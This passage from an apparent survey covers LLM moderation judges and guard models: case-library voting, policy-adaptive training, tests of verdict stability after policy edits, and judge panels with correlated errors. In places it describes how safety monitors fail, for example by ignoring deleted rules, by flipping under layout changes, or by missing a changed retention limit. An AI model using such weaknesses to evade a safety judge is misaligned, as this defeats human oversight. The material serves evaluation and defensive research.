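A platform can also avoid giving the judge any rules. *Case as Judge* describes CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that classifies a post by finding similar posts with known labels. It works in these steps:

1. A model called NoteCap summarises the post in a fixed format, with its topic, main claim and manner of expression. It also keeps six to eight suspicious passages in their original words. Its instructions contain no policy.
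2. Another model turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system finds the 16 past cases with the most similar numbers.
3. Each of the 16 counts as one vote for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. Every case has its own similarity threshold, which is higher for cases where the harm is only implied.
4. The label with the most votes becomes the verdict. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person.

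In symbols, the number of votes for a label $\ell$ on a post *x* is:

$$n_\ell=\bigl|\{c_i\in\mathcal{N}_{16}(x) : s_i\ge\tau_i,\ y_i=\ell\}\bigr|$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_{16}(x)$ is the set of the 16 nearest cases, $s_i$ is the similarity of case $c_i$ to the post, $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that case and $y_i$ is its label.

Moderators change the policy by relabeling the affected cases. Suppose the forum has been removing remarks like "Only a lazy writer would end a story like this" and now decides to allow them. The table shows five of the nearest cases, with invented numbers. The other 11 fall below their thresholds.

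| Past case | Similarity | Threshold | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.80 | violation | no violation |
| B | 0.88 | 0.85 | violation | violation |
| C | 0.86 | 0.80 | violation | no violation |
| D | 0.84 | 0.90 | no violation | no violation |
| E | 0.83 | 0.75 | no violation | no violation |

Case D has no vote because its similarity is below its threshold. Relabelling two cases reverses the verdict, from three votes to one for "violation" to three to one for "no violation", although the models and their instructions are the same.

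To test CaseLaw, the researchers collected 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts about conflict between men and women, and 20 moderators sorted them into four risk levels. The researchers put 40,000 of the posts in the case library, used 5,000 to set the similarity thresholds and kept 5,000 for testing. They then introduced exemptions, such as one for posts that only give legal information. These exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. The next table gives precision (of the posts given a label, the share for which it is correct) and recall (of the posts that should get a label, the share that do). Both are percentages averaged over the four levels.

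| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned model plus retrieved examples) | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

CaseLaw handled the change far better than the other methods, but its library contained the new labels. The sharp fall in the fine-tuned model's scores suggests that it hadn't been retrained on them. The experiment therefore shows that CaseLaw can follow a new policy once its library is relabelled, but not that relabelling works better than retraining a model on the same labels. The model with the policy in its prompt was a mid-sized open one, so a frontier judge may not score as poorly.

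*Case as Judge* calls the method "training-free", but this is true only of policy changes, because the researchers first trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts. Relabelling also takes a lot of work. If the policy change affected the dataset evenly, about 8,000 cases in the library needed new labels. Moderators can find likely candidates by searching for keywords and similar posts, but they still have to inspect them.

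In all five runs, the system found the same five nearest cases for each post tested. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote the summaries instead of NoteCap, the nearest cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. Rewording the policy can't directly change a CaseLaw verdict, because no model receives the policy. *Case as Judge* did not test whether rewording influences the moderators who label the cases, but it could, since paraphrased guidelines have been found to lower agreement among human annotators too.

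A small platform may not have enough cases. F1, averaged over the four levels, was 83.8% with 40,000 cases but only 64.0% with 1,000.

### Written instructions against examples

Past cases can also go into a judge's prompt as examples, next to short definitions of the labels. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared this with written instructions. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts with text and images from the social network Bluesky, in four groups of 1,000: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations, which should be harmless. The researchers labelled every post themselves, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.81).

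The full instructions were about 3,000 words long and included definitions of each label, the principles behind the policy, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' rules, so the details came from a company that supplies its automated classifiers. In the other condition, the judge received ten past decisions for each label and ten safe posts. The table gives F1 scores.

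| Judge | Random posts, instructions | Random posts, examples | Similar to labelled posts, instructions | Similar to labelled posts, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

For Gemini 3.5, the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is meaningless. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, so finding or missing one changes recall by about four percentage points. Other open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, did worse with examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 on the random posts because it missed most of the unsafe ones, though it flagged no safe posts.

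Examples also made labelling the benchmark roughly three times as expensive with the frontier models, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, and about 6.5 times slower with Gemma 4, mainly because each prompt contained many extra images. CaseLaw avoids the added expense and delay because no language model has to read the retrieved cases.

The choice of examples made a large difference. Typical cases of each violation worked best. Choosing the past decisions most similar to the post made the judges flag too many posts, often as rude. A difference in the libraries may explain why this seems to contradict CaseLaw, which relies on similar cases. Bluesky had already labelled all of its similar examples as harmful, so the judges saw a harmless post next to the harmful posts most like it. CaseLaw's library also includes safe posts that resemble violations.

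Compared with definitions alone, detailed instructions roughly halved the share of posts that judges flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. This fits poorly with OpenAI's advice to keep policies to a few hundred words, though that advice was for a different model. But much of the instruction text may have been unnecessary. When Majumdar and colleagues asked judges to cite the rules behind their decisions on the posts Bluesky had labelled, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 each never cited about half of the 177 rules.

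The same two judges cited similar rules when they agreed and quite different ones when they disagreed. Neither written rules nor past decisions had settled the cases where they disagreed. When two of the researchers reviewed those cases to decide which judge had been right, their own agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27).

Guard models did badly even when given the full policy. On random posts, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.24, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, trained to apply different policies, scored 0.13, while its base model scored 0.35. Shieldstral's score was lower because it flagged a third of all posts.

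ModerationBench did not include paraphrased instructions or a changed policy, so it compares the accuracy of rules and examples but not their stability.

### Who labels the cases

The people who label and choose the cases in a case library can shift verdicts, just as an editor can by changing a sentence in a written policy. They may not need to change any labels. When the CaseLaw researchers kept the library at 40,000 cases but included eight times as many cases with the most common label as with the rarest, recall on the worst-performing label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. A forum could therefore become stricter just by adding many more examples of violations.

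Past decisions also include mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues judged that about one in six posts Bluesky had labelled harmful were safe. A judge that learns from such decisions may repeat the errors, and its verdicts become precedents themselves if the platform adds them to its library. To guard against this, CaseLaw holds new cases in a separate store until moderators have checked a sample, and adds a batch to the library only if at least 95% of the sampled labels match the moderators' judgments. This keeps the library consistent with the moderators but can't reveal a mistake that they all make.

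Changes to a library are harder for outsiders to notice than changes to a policy. A forum member can compare two versions of a sentence, but not of 40,000 labels, many of them attached to posts that other people deleted or never made public. CaseLaw keeps a history of relabelled cases and a reason for each label, which would help an auditor with access to the library. Members would still depend on the published policy to know what the forum allows, and the labels could stop matching the policy without any change to its text.

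## Training judges to follow whichever policy they are given

A platform can also keep its policy as ordinary text and train a judge to follow it more closely, but training doesn't always have this effect. Guard models such as Llama Guard did badly on Bluesky posts even with the full policy in the prompt, and DynaGuard often gave the same verdict after researchers deleted the rule behind it.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, show how training can cause this. They fine-tuned a small vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one image policy at a time and tested it under five policies, from very permissive to very strict. When fine-tuned on the most permissive policy, which allows every image, the model was 100% accurate under that policy. But it never flagged anything, so its F1 score under each of the other four was zero. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy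 raised the F1 score under that policy from 70% to 84%, but lowered accuracy under the most permissive one from 47% to 41%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of having the model imitate them, lowered scores under other policies less. This may be because the model learned less, since nearly all the scores stayed within about five points of where they were before training.

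A model that sees only one policy in training has no reason to read it. It can memorise which items are bad.

### The same text with opposite labels

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) train a model on the same text under policies that require different verdicts, so that the correct verdict depends on the policy. They call this method contradictory example training. The model, also named CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), has nine billion parameters and is built on Google's Gemma 2. It answers with a single digit, 0 or 1.

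In one of their examples, a broad hate speech policy prohibits microaggressions (small everyday slights) against many protected groups, and a narrow one prohibits only violent threats against a few groups. The table shows how each policy applies to four invented texts, on the assumption that the broad policy also covers threats.

| Text | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise that an immigrant speaks good English | violation | no violation |
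| A violent threat against a group on both lists | violation | violation |
| A violent threat against a group only on the broad list | violation | no violation |
| A soup recipe | no violation | no violation |

A judge that ignores the policy gives each text the same verdict twice, so it gets at most six of the eight right. More generally, if text *i* is a violation under a share $q_i$ of the policies, the best possible accuracy without reading them is:

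$$A_{\text{blind}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(q_i,\,1-q_i)$$

This is 75% for the table. It would be 50% if every text were a violation under exactly half of the policies, and 100% if no label ever changed. How strongly training pushes a judge to read the policy therefore depends on how many texts have different labels under different policies, which Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report.

They covered seven subjects, including self-harm, harassment and drug sales. For each, they wrote a moderately strict policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five smaller variations of each policy by removing single definitions, such as one protected group from a list.

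### Using a rewording to find unclear rules

If a training policy is vague, the model can fall back on a general sense of what is offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore looked for unclear rules with a procedure they call binocular labeling:

1. They draft a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same texts under both versions.
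3. People review only the texts whose two labels differ and choose the label that better fits the original policy.
4. The researchers clarify the policy and repeat the process until the F1 score between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

The procedure treats a verdict that flips after an equivalent rewording as a sign that the policy is unclear. If each version flags 100 texts and 90 of them are the same, the score is 0.9, even though 20 texts have different labels.

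A label can also flip because SafetyKit's output varies between runs, and the procedure doesn't measure that variation. When SafetyKit misreads both versions the same way, the labels match and nobody reviews them. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that people apply with agreement of at least 0.9, but the procedure compares two sets of labels from one AI tool.

They tested CoPE on texts and policy variants that they had kept out of training. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

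| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 |
| Hate speech from Ethos, an outside dataset | 84 | 84 |

These are good results for a small model, though GPT-4o is now old. The first five test sets were the researchers' own, which probably favoured CoPE. The two models tied on Ethos.

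Overall F1 scores don't measure how often CoPE changed its verdict when a policy variant required it. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that no established measure of steerability existed at the time. They also didn't test whether CoPE's verdicts stayed the same when a policy was reworded without changing its meaning, although they had reworded policies from the labelling. They deliberately varied the meaning of the training policies more than the phrasing. The smaller variations reward a judge for noticing that a few words have been removed, and nobody has checked whether this also makes it react to edits that don't change the policy's meaning.

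### Making the verdict name a rule

Li and colleagues built the Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) in response to their experiments with deleted and shuffled rules. They trained it on about 40,000 items from seven datasets. Each item comes with a newly drawn list of four to ten rules in random order, and in 30% of cases the list includes one or two rules from another dataset. The model has to answer "safe" or give the number of the broken rule, as in "unsafe, policy 3". Since rule 3 differs from list to list, the model can't memorize which number goes with which rule.

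However, the list for an unsafe item always includes the rule it breaks, and Li and colleagues describe no training examples with that rule removed. If an item's label never changes, $A_{\text{blind}}$ is 100% for the choice between "safe" and "unsafe". LPG has to read the list to name the right rule, but it could still learn to decide from the item alone whether to flag it.

The word "latent" refers to LPG's reasoning, which happens in ten internal steps that never become text. For training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote an explanation of each correct verdict, first describing what the user wanted and then which rules applied. LPG learned to carry the gist of these explanations through its internal steps. It took about 0.7 seconds per item on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning.

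On GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which a single rule decides each case, LPG was 96.9% accurate, compared with 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B, but LPG had trained on other items from the same collection. On PolicyGuardBench, which neither LPG nor DynaGuard-4B had trained on, LPG's F1 score was 77.9% and DynaGuard-4B's was 77.0%.

Li and colleagues also tested LPG on an edited version of DynaBench, a benchmark of user-written rules. They shuffled the rules in half of the examples, and in 30% of the unsafe examples they removed every broken rule, which changed the correct verdict to "safe". LPG's accuracy fell only slightly, from 73.9% on the unedited version to 72.2%, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8% on the edited version, two fewer correct verdicts than LPG out of 543.

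The comparison between versions is hard to interpret because the deletions increase the number of safe examples, which helps any judge that rarely flags anything. Plain Qwen3-4B, which misses most violations, improved from 56.9% to 63.1%. The score also combines stability under shuffling with response to the deletions, which are real changes to the policy. Li and colleagues did not repeat their separate probes on LPG, so they did not measure the two abilities separately there. They also did not test paraphrased rules.

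### Pairs of policies for one image

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on opposite verdicts for the same image. They began with 3,000 examples, each with an image and seven policies, one for each type of risk. They randomised the order and labels of the policies so that the model couldn't rely on a rule's position. Then they added 1,908 matched pairs. Each pair uses the same image with two policies, one that blocks it and one that allows it, so a judge that ignores the policy gets exactly half of the verdicts right.

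Ordinary training corrects each answer separately. Song and colleagues added a penalty that compares the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\max\bigl(0,\;m-(s_{\text{block}}-s_{\text{pass}})\bigr)$$

Here $s_{\text{block}}$ and $s_{\text{pass}}$ are the model's scores for the verdict "violation" under the policy that blocks the image and the policy that allows it, and *m* is the gap the researchers want between them. Suppose *m* is 1 and a risky-looking image scores 2.3 under the blocking policy and 2.1 under the permissive one. The penalty is 0.8 because the scores differ by only 0.2. It reaches zero once the scores are at least 1 apart.

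The next table gives the 7-billion-parameter version's Policy Shift Score, which is the percentage of opposite-verdict pairs where it got both verdicts right. The familiar policies appeared in the first round of training, and the new ones appeared in neither round.

| Training | Familiar policies | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| First 3,000 examples | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| Matched pairs as well | 73.8 | 70.4 |

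Training on the pairs made the model better at policies it had never seen and worse at those it had been trained on. With the penalty, this training raised the average F1 score from 72.9% to 76.9%, but without it the score fell to 59.2%. Training the model to write out its reasoning lowered the average to 64.6%, although reasoning before answering had helped general models in other tests.

Randomising the presentation raised the average F1 score after the first round by 7.2 points but lowered the Policy Shift Score on new policies by 9.7. The randomisation was meant to stop the model reacting to superficial features, but it seems to have made the model respond less well to real policy changes, at least until the matched pairs were added.

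The Policy Shift Score measures how a judge responds to real changes in a policy, not whether its verdicts stay the same when the policy is only reworded. The extra policies written for training came with rephrased descriptions, but Song and colleagues don't report testing whether a rephrased policy leads to the same verdict.

### Edits that should matter and edits that should not

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) judges logs of AI agents and requests from users. Its 10,939 training examples have policies of one to 100 rules, and they cover both edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not, more explicitly than the other methods' training data does. Some edits change a permission, threshold or exception while the log stays the same, and the correct verdict changes where the new rule requires it. Others reorder or relabel the rules, or add rules that the agent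 did not break, and the model has to find the same violations as before. A third group keeps the policy and changes what the agent did, for example by having it refuse a request instead of carrying it out.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward for finding *every* broken rule. An exact answer earns 1, and an unreadable one −1. If the set of rules is wrong, the reward is:

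$$R=-0.5+F_{\text{set}}+0.25\,F_{\text{seq}}$$

$F_{\text{set}}$ measures the overlap between the predicted and correct rules, like an F1 score, and $F_{\text{seq}}$ also accounts for their order. If an agent broke rules 2 and 5 and the model predicts only rule 2, both terms are 2/3 and the reward is 0.33. Predicting rules 2, 5 and 7 makes both terms 0.8 and gives a reward of 0.5. Missing both rules gives −0.5. A model that stops at the first violation therefore loses most of the reward, even though its overall verdict is right.

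The table compares accuracy on AdaptiveSafety, the researchers' own test set of 1,000 examples, with accuracy on DynaBench.

| Judge | AdaptiveSafety (%) | DynaBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3 | 71.8 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each do better on the benchmark their own developers built. This suggests that part of what such models learn is the style of a particular collection of policies. GPT-5.2, a general model, beat both guard models on DynaBench.

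Most of AdaGuard's improvement came from the fine-tuning data. The model it started from was 58.9% accurate on AdaptiveSafety, and fine-tuning brought the 8B version to 88.4%. Reinforcement learning then added about one point to the 8B version's accuracy but slightly lowered the 4B version's. Feng and colleagues ran each evaluation once and caution that they prepared the inputs differently for the evaluations before and after reinforcement learning.

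AdaGuard's training included both harmless edits and edits that can change the correct verdict, but its evaluation did not separate them. Feng and colleagues report overall accuracy and how often the model found exactly the right set of rules (77.1% for the 8B version on AdaptiveSafety). They don't report how many verdicts stayed the same after a reordering or changed correctly when a threshold changed. Their harmless edits concern order, labels and length, so even a separate score for those would not cover synonyms or a moved exception.

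### Several policies at once

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to match experts' labels under written policies, and it chose an unusually strict measure for one of its tests. The model receives several policies together with one text and has to give a verdict under each. The text counts as correct only if *every* verdict matches the experts' labels. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

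| Judge | Multi-policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before this training | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before this training | 32.1 |

A judge can score 46.3% and still get most individual verdicts right, because the score counts a case as correct only if the judge is right under every policy. If a judge is right with probability *p* under each of *k* policies, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of them right with probability $p^k$. A score of 46.3% would then correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so the accuracy for a single policy is unknown.

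The training clearly helped, since both model sizes gained more than 11 points over the models they started from. But the policies stayed the same throughout the test, so it doesn't measure whether a judge's verdicts stay the same when a policy is reworded or change when a rule changes. A judge could raise its score by getting better at applying each policy as written.

### Editing the rules of a trained judge

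A more direct test is to edit the policy after training and compare the verdicts. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jev-Guard* with a two-billion-parameter model that reviews AI agents' actions before they take effect. They had trained it on about 378,000 records covering content moderation, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. In the main evaluation, it classified 7,033 cases as safe or unsafe with 93.7% accuracy and an average time of 58 milliseconds.

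Jev-Guard reads the policy and the action once, then produces two outputs. One is a label such as "policy compliant" or "policy violation", and the other is "safe" or "unsafe". For the test, the researchers edited five kinds of rule. One policy originally let agents send public announcements to the company and its partners, and the edited version allowed only company recipients. After that edit, an announcement to a partner should become a violation, while one to a colleague should stay compliant.

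For each kind of rule, six actions needed a new verdict after the edit and six did not. The compliance output was right both before and after the edit for 21 of the 30 actions that needed a new verdict, and for all 30 that didn't. The safety output was right both times for all 30 that needed a new verdict, but for only 24 of the 30 that didn't.

All six of those errors, and six of the compliance output's nine errors, came from a rule limiting how long an agent may keep data. The edit lowered the limit from 90 days to 30.

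| Action | Compliance output | Safety output |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data for 90 days, limit 90 | compliant (right) | safe (right) |
| Keep data for 90 days, limit 30 | compliant (wrong) | unsafe (right) |
| Keep data for 14 days, limit 90 | compliant (right) | unsafe (wrong) |
| Keep data for 14 days, limit 30 | compliant (right) | unsafe (wrong) |

The model's safety output changed correctly after the edit, but its other output did not. Even the correct change isn't good evidence that the model was applying the limit correctly, because under a 90-day limit the safety output accepted 90 days but rejected 14. Without the 14-day cases, the safety output would have shown no errors on these edits.

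Hu and colleagues also tested edits that should not change the verdict. Jev-Guard chose a category from a list for each of 24 actions and got 23 right with the original list. Renaming the categories made four of those 23 verdicts wrong, and reversing the order of the list made five wrong. The model is sensitive to names partly by design, because it chooses the category whose name is numerically closest to its representation of the case. In a separate test on 200 cases, reversing the order of branches in the tree that routes each case to a policy changed no results.

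Jev-Guard also had trouble with some real changes to the categories. When the researchers split "credential access" into access to password files and access to API tokens (keys that programs use to log in), Jev-Guard misclassified all four actions that needed the new distinction. It still scored 83% on the full set of 24 actions because the other 20 didn't depend on the split.

These tests measure stability and response to change separately in the same trained model, which the evaluations of the other methods don't do. The tests are small, though, and the researchers wrote the rule edits themselves. With six actions per kind of rule, one misunderstood number can account for most of the errors.

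Even when a judge correctly changes its verdict to match a changed policy, the agent may still be able to take the same actions. In the full system, a separate permission check decides whether an action goes ahead, and it doesn't use the rules that reviewers apply. If an operator shortened the retention limit in those rules, the review could change to "unsafe" while the agent kept storing data for 90 days.

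## Checking consistency before and after a policy change

Jev-Guard handled most edited rules correctly but made a mistake involving one number, so even a judge trained on many policies needs checking whenever its policy changes. A platform can test a proposed edit with its own judge and posts before the edit affects anyone, without having to establish how robust the judge is in general.

### A test for one edit

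An editor at the writers' forum wants to change the exception from "members may harshly criticise one another's writing" to "members may harshly criticise one another's contributions", and regards this as a tidier word for the same thing. The forum could test the edit in four steps, adapted from the method that Weng and colleagues used on agent logs:

1. Before running anything, write down which verdicts the edit should change, and in which direction. Here the answer is none.
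2. Collect clear cases, ambiguous cases and posts of a kind that the usual benchmark leaves out. For the last group, look for posts that one wording might cover and the other might not.
3. Run the old policy twice and the new policy once on every post, with the same model and settings. The two old runs give the rerun noise.
4. Count the flips by group and direction, then read the posts that flipped.

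The first step prevents the editor from explaining the result away. Without it, an editor who sees verdicts become more lenient may decide that the old rule was always too strict. If the edit actually changes the rule, the forum also needs new labels.

More reruns give a better estimate of the noise, but a few are enough. When Weng and colleagues increased the runs per log from three to six, their noise figures changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

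### Fourteen flips in 200 posts

The table shows an invented result for the forum's edit.

| Posts | Number | Changed when the old policy ran again | Flipped to "no violation" | Flipped to "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ambiguous cases | 60 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Replies from a discussion board | 60 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

The edit flipped 14 of 200 verdicts (7%), three points above the 4% noise rate. This is weak evidence on its own because the noise estimate is based on only eight changes in 200 posts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

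The direction of the flips is more informative. If the edit made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A two-sided sign test gives the probability that 14 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2:

$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{14}{0}+\binom{14}{1}+\binom{14}{2}}{2^{14}} = \frac{2\,(1+14+91)}{16{,}384}\approx 0.013$$

The new wording has therefore probably made the judge more lenient, apparently because "contributions" on the discussion board can include a member's replies as well as their stories. The editor had changed the rule without noticing. Seven of the 12 lenient flips in the table came from that board. Without its posts, the split would have been 5 to 2 (*p* = 0.45), and the edit would probably have passed. The forum has to decide in advance which groups of posts to examine separately, though, because anyone who divides the posts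 in enough ways will find an uneven group by chance.

The coin-toss assumption also requires the same number of runs before and after the change. If a judge returns "violation" 90% of the time on every post, the majority of three old runs will nearly always be "violation", while a single new run will be "no violation" one time in ten. About four in five flips would be lenient even if the policy had not changed.

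A low *p* doesn't show that the 12 lenient verdicts are wrong, or that the edit caused all of them. Some of the 14 flips are probably noise, and single runs can't show which. The forum could find out by rerunning those posts several times under both policies. A high *p* doesn't rule out a problem either. Seven flips each way would give a *p* of 1, although 14 members would have received a different verdict.

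A random sample can easily miss rare kinds of post. If one kind makes up 1% of a forum's posts, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. Even if no verdicts flip in that sample, the true flip rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 verdicts a day on a platform that judges a million posts daily. Judges are also weaker on some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. A platform should therefore count flips separately for each category and test extra posts from the rare ones.

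### Stress tests, and judges that are consistently wrong

A judge that ignores the policy would also give the same verdicts after a rewording, so the forum should include a change that ought to alter some verdicts, such as a ban on harsh criticism.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that judges can be much better at keeping a verdict than at changing one when they should. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When the researchers edited a claim without affecting the correct verdict, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When an edit did affect the correct verdict, they changed it only 31.9% of the time. A judge with a high consistency score may therefore be consistently wrong. The researchers edited the claims rather than the policy, but the same logic applies to a policy test.

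*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool of the same name from the RAND Corporation that automates many tests of this kind. The tool keeps the policy fixed and alters the text under judgment, for example by paraphrasing it, changing its layout or length, or rewriting it so that the correct verdict reverses. It also sends the judge identical copies to measure random variation in its verdicts. People can accept, correct or reject each altered text before the judge receives it. This review proved necessary for logs of AI agents, where reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 logs that the software had rewritten to break a rule.

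The researchers tried the tool on four judges and four benchmarks. The table gives average scores, in percent, for three of the benchmarks. A higher score means more verdicts matched the expected one. Each layout range covers three kinds of change.

| Benchmark | Identical copies | Paraphrased text | Changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security misuse, FORTRESS | 83 | 58 | 73–83 |
| Harmful content, HarmBench | 68 | 72 | 50–62 |
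| Student essays scored from 1 to 6 | 38 | 60 | 35–53 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does. But on the essays, judges did about as badly on identical copies as on text with a new layout, so the new layout may not have caused the errors. Most tests also used only ten items, so one item changes a judge's score by ten points. The harness is more useful as a template than as a ranking of judges. A platform could use it to generate test items, but would need to add its own policy edits because the harness doesn't cover them.

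### Several wordings or several judges

A platform can also try to stabilise verdicts while the judge is at work, by asking more than once and taking the majority. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is:

$$3\,(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3 = 0.027+0.001 = 0.028$$

If three judges were each wrong on 10% of posts and their errors were independent, a majority vote would reduce the error rate to 2.8%. But judges often make mistakes on the same posts. If 5% of posts contained a kind of sarcasm that fooled all three, and the judges' other errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 5.8% of posts, even with each judge still wrong on 10%. Adding more judges with the same weakness could never bring the majority's error rate below 5%.

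In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this overlap with nine models from seven developers. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and a verdict counted as wrong if it differed from that of most of 100 human annotators. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effectively independent votes is:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

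On the main dataset, the panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member was 71.8% accurate. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so the correct answer was often debatable. Results might be better in everyday moderation.

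Other panels have gained just as little. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, and Dev and colleagues' best trio only matched their two best judges. The median of three language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) was less accurate than the best comparable judge on every set of items, by up to 14.7 points. A platform with reliable labels may therefore do better by finding its best judge than by adding weaker ones.

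Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on logs of coding agents. The errors still weren't independent. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors that either model made, independent models with similar accuracy would overlap by about 4% and 7%. When single judges in the same study voted repeatedly on the same item, most of the improvement came within three to five votes, since further votes can't correct an error that a judge makes every time.

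Choosing different kinds of models helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than groups of similar ability on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a benchmark where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered.

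Differences between systems can also be systematic. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems for detecting hate speech, including general models and specialised moderation services. The systems rated identical sentences markedly differently, especially for some of the 125 demographic groups tested. Some of these services apply their developer's own definition of hate speech, so the ratings reflect differences in policy as well as differences between models. Replacing one member of a panel could therefore make moderation stricter for posts about one group and more lenient for posts about another.

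The other way to collect votes is to keep one judge and reword its instructions. Averaging the verdicts should cancel some of the effects of individual wordings, but there is no evidence from content policies, and Weng and colleagues leave the idea to future research. Subasic and colleagues tested it on other judging tasks with five wordings each. On yes-or-no questions, the original wording gave the consensus verdict 94.7% of the time, so a platform would have to run five judgments per item to change about one verdict in 20, and the consensus could still be wrong.

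On rating scales, the majority score across wordings correlated less well with human scores than the original wording alone did on two of three datasets. The best results came from keeping only items on which more than half of the wordings agreed, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63. Much of that improvement may come from dropping difficult items. On one dataset, the correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.51 when the researchers assigned average scores to the dropped items.

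To save money, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which items need to be judged under extra wordings. They report that it recovered 86% of the decisions from full voting at about twice the cost of a single judgment, rather than five times. The cost estimate assumes that the classifier spares 69% of all items the extra wordings, but 69% is its success rate on items whose verdict was already stable. On rating scales, where only 44% of items were stable, their figures imply a cost closer to three times that of a single judgment. They did not compare rewording the question with repeating it unchanged, so some of the benefit may come from repetition.

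No vote can correct an instruction that misleads every voter, as Ding and colleagues found when their three-judge panel shared a harmful rubric.

### When to ask a person

A judge can leave doubtful posts to a human moderator. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a method that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people on the items a judge decides. On a subset of Chatbot Arena, it kept agreement above 80% while deciding almost 80% of the items. The guarantee depends on human decisions collected in advance, so a platform that changes its rules would need to collect new decisions.

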